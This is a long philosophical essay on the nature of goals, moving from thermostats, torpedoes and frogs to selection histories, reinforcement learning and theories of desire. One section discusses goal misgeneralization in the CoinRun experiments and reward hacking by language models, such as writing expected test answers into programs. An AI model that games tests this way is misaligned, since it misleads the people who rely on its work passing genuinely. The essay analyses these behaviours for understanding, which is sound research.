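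Gerd Sommerhoff, who worked on the theory of biology, asked how a system's responses come to match its circumstances. If a ship turns and the torpedo chasing it changes course so that the two still meet, the match is no accident, because the torpedo would also have changed course to meet the ship if it had turned the other way.

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with persistence, in which a system adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives Nagel's example of the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water when the figure rises, and other tissues release water into the blood when it falls.

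Both properties are matters of degree, and knowing about them helps us predict what a system will do when we get in its way. But Okasha points out that people often lack them. Someone may pursue a goal briefly and then drop it, and a person who fails at something may change the goal instead of the method. A defender could reply that people are persistent for as long as they have the goal. That may be true, but it doesn't help an observer who relies on persistence to tell whether someone has a goal, because the observer would already need to know that to know when to expect persistence.

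The marble raises the opposite problem, since it has both plasticity and persistence but doesn't seem to have a goal. It is not an unusual case. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Patrick Suppes reports Nagel's observation that classical mechanics can be stated in the language of goals. Suppes also mentions the study of stability in mechanics, which resembles what biologists say about persistence. If plasticity and persistence were enough for goal-directedness, systems throughout physics would count as having goals.

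### Nagel's independence condition

Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added a further requirement, which he called orthogonality. Roughly, the variables that control the process must be independent of one another, so that the laws of physics do not let us work out one from another at the same moment. The marble is supposed to fail. If it is a small distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, the force pulling it back is

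F = −mgx/R,

where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Once we know where the marble is, we know the force. In a heated room, by contrast, a temperature of 17 degrees is compatible with any setting of the heater. Somebody could unplug it or turn it up by hand.

This distinction is hard to defend, though it looks right. While the thermostat is connected, the room's temperature determines the heater's output as surely as the marble's position determines the force on it. The temperature and the output become independent only if we imagine cutting the wire between the thermostat and the heater. But we can also imagine tilting the bowl or holding a magnet underneath it, which would change the force at a given position. If tilting the bowl gives us a different system, cutting the wire seems to do so too.

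The result also depends on which variables we choose. A marble can pass through any point in the bowl at any speed, so its position and speed are independent, and both affect how it gets to the bottom. If we choose those as the controlling variables, the marble passes the test. Nagel could reply that they are the wrong variables because they do not include a disturbance and a response to it. But then we must already know which part of the system is responding in order to choose the variables.

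Unlike the marble, the thermostat has a separate part that links the temperature to the heating, and we can remove that part without changing the room or the heater. But this difference is in how the thermostat is built, and the original plan was to define goals without looking inside the system. Okasha draws a similar lesson from the whole debate and thinks it better to give up the behaviourist approach and appeal directly to internal factors.

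### Guidance from outside

The biologist Dan McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock instead look for an explanation outside the system. In their field theory, something is goal-directed when it moves within a larger field that guides it. McShea explains in *Recent Research* that a homing torpedo's field is the sound spreading from the target ship. This accounts for the torpedo's persistence and plasticity because the sound can guide it wherever it strays within range. The explanation doesn't require the ship or the future collision to pull the torpedo along.

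The conference abstract *Field goals* applies the theory to a sunflower that follows the sun, and says that without the sun's rays the head would stop moving because it would have no direction. But young sunflowers turn back towards the east during the night, before there are any rays to follow. A field theorist can look for another field inside the plant, but the more often guidance turns out to be internal, the less the theory differs from its rivals. Human wants raise the same difficulty, and McShea calls applying the theory to them speculative.

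Gravity surrounds the marble and directs it from anywhere in the bowl, so the marble has a goal unless gravity is somehow the wrong sort of field. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, which describes a grant for developing the theory, acknowledges that what counts as a directing field needs more work. In *Agency as internal control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish having a goal from being an agent, which requires a certain internal organisation that gives the thing some control. They could then accept that the marble is goal-directed but deny that it is an agent, though "goal-directed" would no longer mark the difference that most people wanted the term to mark.

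### Basins and targets

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint explicitly counts the marble as an optimising system. Flint defines such a system by the configurations it can be in, a set of target configurations, and a larger set called the basin of attraction. The system tends to move from anywhere in the basin to the target set, even if something disturbs it along the way. The condition about disturbances adds little, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance tends to move to the target set anyway.

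A ball in a valley is an optimising system under this definition. So is a building site with workers, materials and a plan, because the workers will replace a wall if somebody removes it. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it stays there.

Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and eventually reaches about 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the guess eventually returns to about 1.414.

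The basin is smaller than the one Flint suggests, which includes every number the computer can store. If somebody changes the guess to −1, the program settles on −1.414, which also makes the expression zero. If they change it to 30, the next guess is about −78 and the one after is about 1,800, so the program is overshooting like the runaway heating unit. Even for a program of a few lines, it takes some work to find out which end states it reaches and from which starting guesses.

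Optimising systems differ in degree. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley, the system becomes more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. The system also becomes what Flint calls retargetable, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill. No tiny change to the ball or the valley would do that. Retargetability seems to me to separate the thermostat from the marble better than Nagel's independence condition does, since the thermostat has a dial. But it can't be a requirement for having a goal, because a man with a lifelong ambition that nothing could alter would still have a goal.

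### Filan's bottle cap

People often cite Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* against definitions of this kind, although Filan was writing about a different one. On that definition, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan objects that a bottle would lose its water much sooner without its cap, yet the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Similarly, Filan would have much less money without a liver, but the liver is not optimising Filan's bank balance.

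Filan later noticed that the definition also fails in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a type of example that Harry Frankfurt used to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose one robot is pushing a ball to the bottom of a valley, and a second is standing by to push it there if the first is missing. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, but the first robot is still the one doing the optimising.

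Flint answers the bottle cap example well. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out doesn't tend to go back in. Flint has to give up more to answer the liver example. Flint says that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

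However, we usually want to know about a part of a system rather than the whole. A cat and a mouse in a closed room tend towards a state in which the cat has caught the mouse, from nearly any starting positions. The pair has this tendency, and the mouse's movements contribute to it as much as the cat's do, but only the cat wants the mouse to be caught. Flint allows that in some systems we can pick out the part that brings about the end state, as with a robot moving a vase, but offers no general rule for finding it. Filan thinks a better definition would refer to how a system works inside, and said in a later review that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

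### Looking for what is not there

In the late 1950s the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems for accounts of this kind, and both also apply to the newer versions. The first is that a goal-object may be missing. A mouse can look for cheese in a house that has none, and Okasha mentions a salmon on its way to a home stream that has dried up. The missing cheese sends no signals and fills the house with no smell. In Flint's terms, a house without cheese lies outside the basin of any system whose target is a mouse eating cheese.

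The best reply is that the mouse is disposed to reach cheese. It would end up eating some if there were any, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. We can test this by putting cheese in various places and watching what the mouse does. The reply works well for the mouse, provided we can say in which circumstances it should be expected to reach the cheese. We would have to exclude cheese in a sealed jar, which the mouse can't get to, and cheese beside a sleeping cat, which it might avoid.

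Defining goals as end states that a system steers towards works much less well for goals that nothing could achieve. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians have since proved that this is impossible, so Hobbes would not have succeeded under any circumstances. Under many circumstances, though, he would have ended up with a faulty proof that convinced him, as he did more than once. If we go by where his efforts tended to lead, his goal was to be convinced. But he wanted to square the circle, and he would have been dismayed to learn that he had only persuaded himself.

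### Too many end states

Scheffler's other problem is that behaviour reliably leads to more than one result. When the mouse finds the cheese, it also gets fatter, leaves crumbs and reduces the amount of cheese in the house. All of these happen whichever route it takes.

The problem goes beyond a few side effects, because a system that always ends up in some target set T also always ends up in every larger set that contains T. A torpedo that always hits the ship also always hits something, and always ends up in the sea. The largest such set contains every possible outcome, which makes the goal trivial. Choosing the smallest set doesn't help, because it makes every detail that the successful runs share part of the goal, such as having used up some fuel. *Defining optimization* mentions the extreme case, in which someone assumes that the system was optimising for exactly what happened. It does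 not regard this as a serious challenge, but accepts that a good definition should deal with it.

Experiments can rule out many candidate goals. In the philosopher Larry Wright's example, which Okasha discusses, plankton move up and down in the water during the day. This affects the light they receive and other things that vary with it, such as the oxygen supply. When an experimenter uses artificial lamps to change only the light, the plankton follow the light. Wright concludes that their goal is to keep the light constant, even if they benefit from something else.

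The same method gives a more awkward result for the torpedo. If a loudspeaker in the water plays the sound of engines, the torpedo will head for it and ignore a silent ship. By Wright's reasoning, the torpedo's goal is to reach the source of the noise, so it has succeeded. Most people would say that the loudspeaker fooled it. But we can't justify that from the steering alone, because whenever a system goes to the wrong thing, we can redescribe its goal so that the thing was right. We don't do this when a man follows a stranger through a crowd because she is wearing a coat like his wife's; we don't conclude that he was after the coat.

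Experiments will also always leave more than one candidate goal. The torpedo may steer by keeping the sound equally loud in two microphones. If it always finds the source of the noise this way, no arrangement of ships and loudspeakers will show whether its goal is to reach the source or to keep the two signals equal until it hits something. An engineer could distinguish these goals by tampering with the microphones, but would then face the same question about the signals further along the wire.

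We can therefore use a system's steering to narrow down what it might want, but not to settle on one thing. From the torpedo's movements, we can tell that it is not after the seabed and that it will turn if the noise moves. To say that it is after ships, and that the loudspeaker is a mistake, we need to know more than how it moves. This might be what its designers built it to do or, for an animal, what natural selection favoured or what the animal has in mind.

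## Goals fixed by a history of selection or training

We can't tell from a torpedo's steering alone that it is making a mistake when it heads for a loudspeaker. Some philosophers therefore ask why it steers as it does. The torpedo has its homing mechanism because such mechanisms tend to find ships, and on this view that is why heading for the loudspeaker is a mistake.

### Wright's "because"

Larry Wright put the idea into a formula in 1976. Something (S) does B for the sake of G if and only if

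1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble meets only the first condition, since gravity and the slope are enough to explain why it rolls. The mouse meets both conditions if its searching tends to lead to food and it searches because searching tends to lead to food. Searching also tends to leave crumbs on the floor, but the mouse doesn't search because of the crumbs. The second condition therefore rules out side effects that someone observing only steering couldn't rule out.

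Wright had already applied similar reasoning to the parts of animals. The function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping results from having a heart and explains why animals have hearts. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it doesn't explain why animals have them. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's 1973 article with reorienting the whole debate about functions.

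Critics soon found effects that meet Wright's "because" condition but don't seem to be functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. By Wright's reasoning, the leak has the function of poisoning people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. By the same reasoning, his grip would have the function of letting electricity run through him. Wright accepted this example and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means it must be adaptive.

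The formula also has trouble with behaviour that fails to reach its goal. Hobbes tried to square the circle, but his efforts had no tendency to do so, because it is impossible. *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) includes impossible goals among its objections. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, thinks it would be arbitrary to set how often a behaviour must succeed before we can say that it "tends" to. Courtship displays are for attracting mates even if most of them fail.

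### Millikan's proper functions

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, bases a thing's function on its history rather than its present tendencies. Roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that did. New things can also have functions. If a device has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by producing something else, its product has that function too. This gives a purpose to a newly learned habit, or to a can opener of a completely new design, even one that doesn't work.

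Against those who say that the mouse is disposed to reach cheese in the right circumstances, Millikan also argues that we need history to say which circumstances are right. A mouse will run from a cat, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. We can't use average circumstances either, because if somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, where the remaining mouse would mainly be disposed to explode. For Millikan, the relevant circumstances are roughly those in which the behaviour helped earlier mice to survive.

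Her account can explain Scheffler's cases of a missing goal-object. A mouse searching a house with no food in it is still looking for food, because such searching led its ancestors to food and that success explains why mice search today. The explanation depends only on the food those ancestors found, so there need not be any in the house. The same reasoning applies to the salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream.

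Desires for things that never existed are harder to explain by past selection. The British philosopher David Papineau holds that what satisfies a desire is the effect for which past selection favoured it, but nobody's ancestors benefited from finding a unicorn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the further example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has had this desire yet, so it has no record of success. Defenders can reply that people build such desires out of simpler concepts, each with its own history. Hobbes could then want to square the circle because he had the concepts of a square, a circle and equal area. This seems the right reply, but philosophers and psychologists don't agree on which concepts are simple or how people build the others from them.

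### The frog

A frog feeds by snapping at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past it, the frog may snap at that too. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a history of selection can't settle whether this is a mistake. As long as flies and small, dark, moving things always went together, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

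The standard reply is that a trait's function includes only the effects that caused selection to favour it. The heart's pumping and thumping also always went together, but only pumping helped animals to survive. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which let the frog catch them, which fed it and so helped it to survive and breed, and every step contributed to selection.

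Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander pick different steps. Millikan asks what has to be there for the mechanisms that use the detector's signal to do their job. They need food, so the signal is mistaken when a pellet sets it off. Neander looks at what the visual system can respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it, and the signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. On her view, the frog has seen the pellet correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch the experimenter's hand has misperceived the hand.

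Papineau and Dennett think that the states of a creature as simple as a frog may have no definite content, and that this is not a problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that the same reasoning would probably leave many human brain states without definite content, which fits badly with cognitive science.

The disagreement between Millikan and Neander may be less serious for goals than it looks, because what an animal sees can differ from what it is after. A cook who reaches for salt, thinking it is sugar, sees white grains and wants sugar. Similarly, the frog may see a speck and be after food. But this doesn't explain why we should say the frog's goal is food rather than some later effect of eating. Selection favoured snapping because it also led to surviving and breeding, yet we don't usually say that a snapping frog is trying to have tadpoles. If a full frog stops snapping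 whether or not it has bred, that is a good reason to say its goal is food, but the reason concerns how the frog works now, not its ancestors.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact duplicate of himself that came into existence by accident. In the usual version, lightning strikes a swamp and scattered molecules happen to form the duplicate. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house, talks to his friends and reaches for a cup of coffee. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so if goals depend on history, he isn't trying to get the coffee. In an informal survey in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the Swampman case was the main reason the philosophers asked did not accept that mental states get their contents from such a history.

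Millikan accepts the result and compares the duplicate to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can mistake fool's gold for gold because it has the features they usually recognise gold by. She offers her account as a theory of what purposes are, like chemists' discovery of what gold is, rather than as a description of how people use the word "purpose". In the real world, nothing as intricate as a human body appears without a history of selection, so such features are reliable signs of purpose, but having them is not the same as having a purpose.

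Fred Dretske, who also held a historical view, imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in its "tank". Nobody built the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though our first reaction might be to call it broken. Dretske thought that if we correct that reaction, perhaps we should correct our reaction to Swampman too.

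A milder reply is that Swampman soon acquires a history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, requires only that mental contents depend on structures that persist for the right kind of reason. If reaching for cups gets Swampman coffee, and he keeps reaching for them for that reason, he has begun to meet this kind of requirement.

The comparison with gold supports Millikan only if history explains what goals are supposed to explain. History explains why there are creatures that reach for cups, and why we can call a gauge or a heart defective. But we also attribute goals to predict what somebody will do next. If a friend moves the cup, Swampman will reach further, for the same physical reasons Davidson would. His lack of a past makes no difference when we predict what he will do, but it matters if we want to say that something in him has gone wrong, because there is no earlier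 success to compare it with.

### Borrowed purposes and a system's own

On Millikan's account, the torpedo has a purpose because its designers made it to hit ships. But hitting ships may not be the torpedo's own goal, since that purpose may come only from the navy. A thing can have a function without having goals. A can opener's function is to open cans and a heart's is to pump blood, but neither wants or pursues anything.

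Dretske thought that learning sets a bird apart from a thermostat. A bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them good to eat learns to pick them out from the rest. An internal state that goes with red pellets then causes the pecking, because the bird learned that connection from its own experience. A thermostat also has an internal state that causes it to act, but its maker supplied the connection.

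Butlin argues that only some kinds of learning give a system goals. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning. For each picture in training, it produced a probability for every category, and an algorithm compared these with the correct label and adjusted the network. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since an internal pattern that correlates with pandas comes to produce the answer "panda". But its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing in order to make another possible.

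In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, the reward, after each action, and the action also affects the situation that it faces next. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from doing a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

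Suppose a robot can pick up a crumb, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or open a door, which gives no reward. Behind the door is a lever, and pressing it gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half of the difference. The first time the robot presses the lever, the difference is 10, so the estimate for the lever rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the difference is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the crumb can never exceed 1, so from now on the robot will prefer to open the door, even though opening it gives no reward itself.

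The robot opens the door because doing so leads to reward later, which is close to what Wright's second condition requires. The robot's own experience produced this tendency, whereas a robot programmed to follow a fixed route through a maze would get its route from the programmer. According to Butlin, a system has goals of its own if it learned to act as it does through a process sensitive to what its actions make possible. The goals are still the system's own if a company chose the reward, just as the bird's goals are its own even though it didn't choose which pellets would taste good.

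Butlin concludes that a system keeps its goals after engineers switch off its learning, because its past still explains what it does. But if engineers use supervised learning to train a second system to copy the first, the copy has no goals, even if the two always act alike. Butlin says the same of Swampman, at least when he first appears. Language models that have learned only to predict the next word don't qualify, since their predictions in training had no effect on the text that came next. A model that also went through reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as repairing programs, would seem to qualify.

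*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it took different actions. By that definition, Swampman is an agent immediately, and so is a copy that can model the results of its actions. The robot with the lever may not be an agent, because it stores only estimates of reward and has no model of what is behind the door. Each test counts some systems as agents that the other excludes, and the choice between them depends largely on whether we want to explain how a system came to act as it does or how it produces its actions now.

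### CoinRun

Even if reinforcement learning gives a system a goal, we still have to ask which one. The frog's problem came up again in an experiment with the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

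After training, the agent was good at reaching the end of the level. The experimenters then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin it was meant to get and ran on to the end.

The agent picked up many coins on the way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, so most of this success is weak evidence of what the agent was after. Even the small difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava, not from going after coins.

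Langosco and colleagues could change the agent's history, which nobody can do with the frog. When they put the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the resulting agents were much better at going for it. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. The original training had given the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

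Another of their games shows that a means can become something the agent pursues for its own sake. The agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the extra keys were useless, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants and produced people who care about food and love.

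The CoinRun agent is an awkward case for a historical account. Only the coin ever gave a reward, so we can say that running right had the function of getting coins, and that an agent that runs past one has failed. This fairly describes what went wrong in training, but anyone predicting the agent's next move should expect it to go right. Its history explains why it runs right, but doesn't make the coin what it pursues.

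### Whether reward becomes the goal

The CoinRun agent could have earned more reward by stopping for the coin, so it wasn't pursuing reward either. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect trained systems to pursue reward. In training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This works whether or not anything in the network represents the number, so a system need not come to want reward, as people often assume it will.

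Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. For example, if its task is to eat pizza, it would give up the pizza to get the reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward at all, but Turner doubts that training will usually produce such agents.

The main reply is that this depends on the training method. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world. The CoinRun agent was trained this way. Butlin describes a different algorithm, R-Max, that keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each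 situation. It looks several steps ahead and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. If its tables included a switch that produced reward without any work, it would go to the switch whenever doing so gave the highest total. It is hard to deny that R-Max pursues reward, at least as its tables record it.

The "reward hypothesis" is a different claim: that we can think of every goal as the maximisation of some reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions this hypothesis. Even if it were true, it wouldn't follow that a system pursues the particular signal its trainers used. We could describe the CoinRun agent's running to the right as maximising a reward for distance, but nobody gave it such a reward.

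Language models often get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write the expected test answers directly into a program instead of making the program work. Some critics of Turner think language models do pursue reward. Turner's defenders reply that finding an unintended solution is different from seeking the reward signal for its own sake, for example by looking for whatever text a scoring model rates most highly.

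If a model writes the test answers into its program, that is good evidence that it isn't simply trying to produce a working program. It is much weaker evidence that the model wants reward, because passing the tests and getting the reward went together in training, as specks and food did for the frog. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter would have to give the model a choice between passing the tests for no reward and failing them for a high reward.

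## Desires as inner states that explain action

When a man runs for a train, we usually explain it by saying that he wants to be home by six and believes that no later train will get him there, rather than by citing his training or what his ancestors did. On this view, a goal is the object of a desire, and a desire is an inner state that combines with beliefs to cause action. The view is only as clear as its notion of desire, which philosophers have defined in at least half a dozen ways.

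### Trying to get

"The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", Anscombe wrote. It is a good sign but a poor definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a mango when she has none in the house and can't face going to the shop. She is not trying to get one, though she would if it were more convenient. So we might say instead, with p standing for any state of affairs:

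- A creature desires that p if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring about p.

This lets in too much. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. The usual remedy, which the philosopher Michael Smith defends, is to bring in beliefs:

- A creature desires that p if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring about p.

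The woman does not look for ways to stutter, so under this definition she no longer counts as wanting to. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, notes that perceptions and memories can take the place of beliefs, which makes the definition easier to apply to a dog.

Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault (miss both serves and lose the point). The belief makes him nervous, and his nerves make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Millikan and Papineau can answer that a desire has the function of bringing about its object, whereas his belief doesn't have the function of producing double faults. That answer makes desire depend on history again. A simpler answer is that the player is not disposed to do *whatever*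 he believes will make him double-fault, since he wouldn't fetch a heavier racket if he thought that would also do it.

The definition may also exclude some desires. People say they would like never to have been born, which no action could bring about. Somebody might also want a committee to decide in her favour without her doing anything to influence it. In Lauria and Deonna's essay collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the person in the committee example can still act on her desire. She can keep away from the committee, and if her well-connected uncle plans to make phone calls for her, she can ask him not to.

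They reply differently about the first person. It is enough for being disposed to act that he would act if he came to think some action would help. But they also hold that a person cannot desire something if he is sure that nothing he could do would promote it, so on their view his state is a wish. English usage offers some support for this, since we say "I wish that I had been there" but not "I want that I had been there". A drawback of the view is that a prisoner who becomes certain that nothing could ever free him stops desiring freedom and only wishes for it, even if it matters to him as much as before.

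The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case, the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather but can't act at all, not even by deciding to imagine something. Döring and Eker argue that such a creature could still have a disposition to act. If Wendy the Weather Watcher longs for snow, she would imagine snow if she could and thought it would help. She would not do the same for rain. They conclude that Wendy has a wish, whereas Strawson thought she could have a desire, because she could be pleased when it snowed.

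### Pleasure

Strawson's remark suggests a definition that leaves action out:

- A creature desires that p if and only if it is disposed to be pleased when it seems that p, and displeased when it seems that not-p.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defends a revised version because people can lose a desire when they learn it will be satisfied. Charlotte wants to watch a certain sport again, but she would lose interest if she learned that she would, or wouldn't, get the chance. Smithies therefore defines desire by how a person feels when imagining the thing. Charlotte enjoys the thought of watching the sport, which is enough for her to count as wanting to watch it.

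This definition makes it easy to see how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel. The definition also gives a plausible result in an example adapted from David Lewis, in which a man holds his hand over a flame. The pain feels to him as it would to us, but it makes him prolong whatever causes it. Smithies says the man wants the pain to stop, a conclusion that is hard to reach with a definition based on action.

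Other cases are harder to explain in terms of pleasure. Bob wants to walk to a distant shop in the hot sun because it is the only way to get beer, but he takes no pleasure in the thought of the walk. Smithies replies that pleasure, like desire, can be instrumental, so Bob may be pleased by the walk as a way of getting beer. A man may also enjoy daydreaming about leaving his family to live alone in the woods. Smithies says he does have some desire to go, though a much weaker one than his desire to stay. It seems just as likely that he only wants to daydream about it.

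A different worry is that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what we want, and an effect can't be the same thing as its cause. There is a further difficulty for an account of goals, because Smithies allows that the Weather Watchers' feelings might have no effects. If so, those feelings may amount to desires, but they can't explain anyone's actions.

### Seeming good and holding attention

Anscombe herself did not think that trying was enough. As *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) recounts, she held that we can make sense of somebody's wanting a thing only if he sees it "under the aspect of some good". Some philosophers turn this requirement into a definition:

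- A creature desires that p if and only if it believes that p is good.
- A creature desires that p if and only if p appears good to it.

Rats are a problem both for the view that desiring something means believing it is good and for the view that it means perceiving it as good. They seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but it is doubtful that they have any concept of goodness. The second view is less demanding, since things can look a certain way to an animal that has no beliefs about the matter. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that rats perceive anything as good either.

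Döring and Eker add some human cases. At the start of a business meeting, a man remembers a joke that is offensive and not even funny. He sees nothing good in telling it, yet he feels some desire to. For the reverse case, they imagine that Pollyanna, the relentless optimist of children's fiction, has been sentenced to six years in prison for a theft she didn't commit. She manages to believe that this is good, because she will have time to read, but it doesn't follow that she wants to go.

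Pineda-Oliva has a more general objection. Someone who wants to speak to her boss about a pay rise stops wanting to once she has done it, though having spoken to the boss may still seem just as good to her. Her desire should have continued if it consisted in the conversation seeming good, but we can explain why the desire ended if it was a disposition to bring the conversation about.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon links desire to attention instead. On his view, a person desires p if the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention goes insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. This describes well someone who keeps noticing the attractions of a new computer after concluding that she has no reason to buy one. But it covers only part of how desire affects attention. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice the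 score on a television across the room and overhear strangers discussing the game, even if she is not thinking about why it would be good for Ohio State to win.

### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder looked for the answer in the brain. He argued that one structure, the reward system that releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and some of the habits of attention that go with wanting. Its output drives a form of unconscious learning, and Schroeder identified desire with its part in that learning:

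- A creature desires that p if and only if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

Carolyn Morillo had identified the same system but thought its activity was pleasure itself. The evidence is somewhat against her, because rats without the system can apparently still enjoy tastes.

Schroeder's definition implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it could not move, had no feelings about the weather or anything else, and had no inclination to act. Most people find this hard to accept. Schroeder can reply, much as Millikan did with fool's gold, that the familiar signs of a thing are not the thing itself, so a desire might exist without them. The definition also explains why a parent who does less for a child when sleepy may not care any less, since sleepiness can weaken a desire's effects without changing the desire.

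But what drives learning can differ from what guides behaviour. The coin in CoinRun shaped what the agent learned, yet the trained agent ran past it. This is not quite a counterexample, because the game supplied the reward and the agent need not have represented the coin as rewarding. Still, it suggests that to explain a system's current behaviour, we should look for something that affects that behaviour now.

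A last option, taken by functionalist versions of this approach, is to count an inner state as a desire if it plays enough of these roles, such as moving us to act, pleasing us when it seems satisfied and holding our attention. This fits ordinary cases, in which the roles go together. It doesn't clearly settle whether the Weather Watchers have desires, but perhaps that question has no clear answer.

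### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case that sharply divides the defenders of these definitions. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear anything or as a means to any other end, and he sees nothing good in it.

The man's state is directed at one outcome, the radio's being on, rather than another, so it meets the condition that survived from Chesterton's argument. He also acts on his beliefs about which radios are off. Yet Quinn thought that the state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so has no downside. It may explain his movements, but in Quinn's words, quoted by Smithies, "it does not make the act sensible". Many philosophers have concluded that the man doesn't really want to turn radios on, and that a bare disposition is therefore not a desire.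 They disagree about what he lacks. Quinn said it was the thought that something good would come of turning radios on, and Smithies says it is pleasure in the idea.

Döring and Eker point out that the man would be no easier to understand, and possibly harder, if he believed that turning on radios was good for its own sake. They think the case leaves out too much for us to judge whether he has a desire. He may have an absurd goal, and "pursuing an absurd goal is still pursuing a goal". Or he may have a compulsion that interrupts his plans and feels alien to him. In that case he has no desire, but we can say so without mentioning goodness. A desire disposes people to form intentions and fit them into longer plans, whereas people treat a compulsion as an obstacle to plan around.

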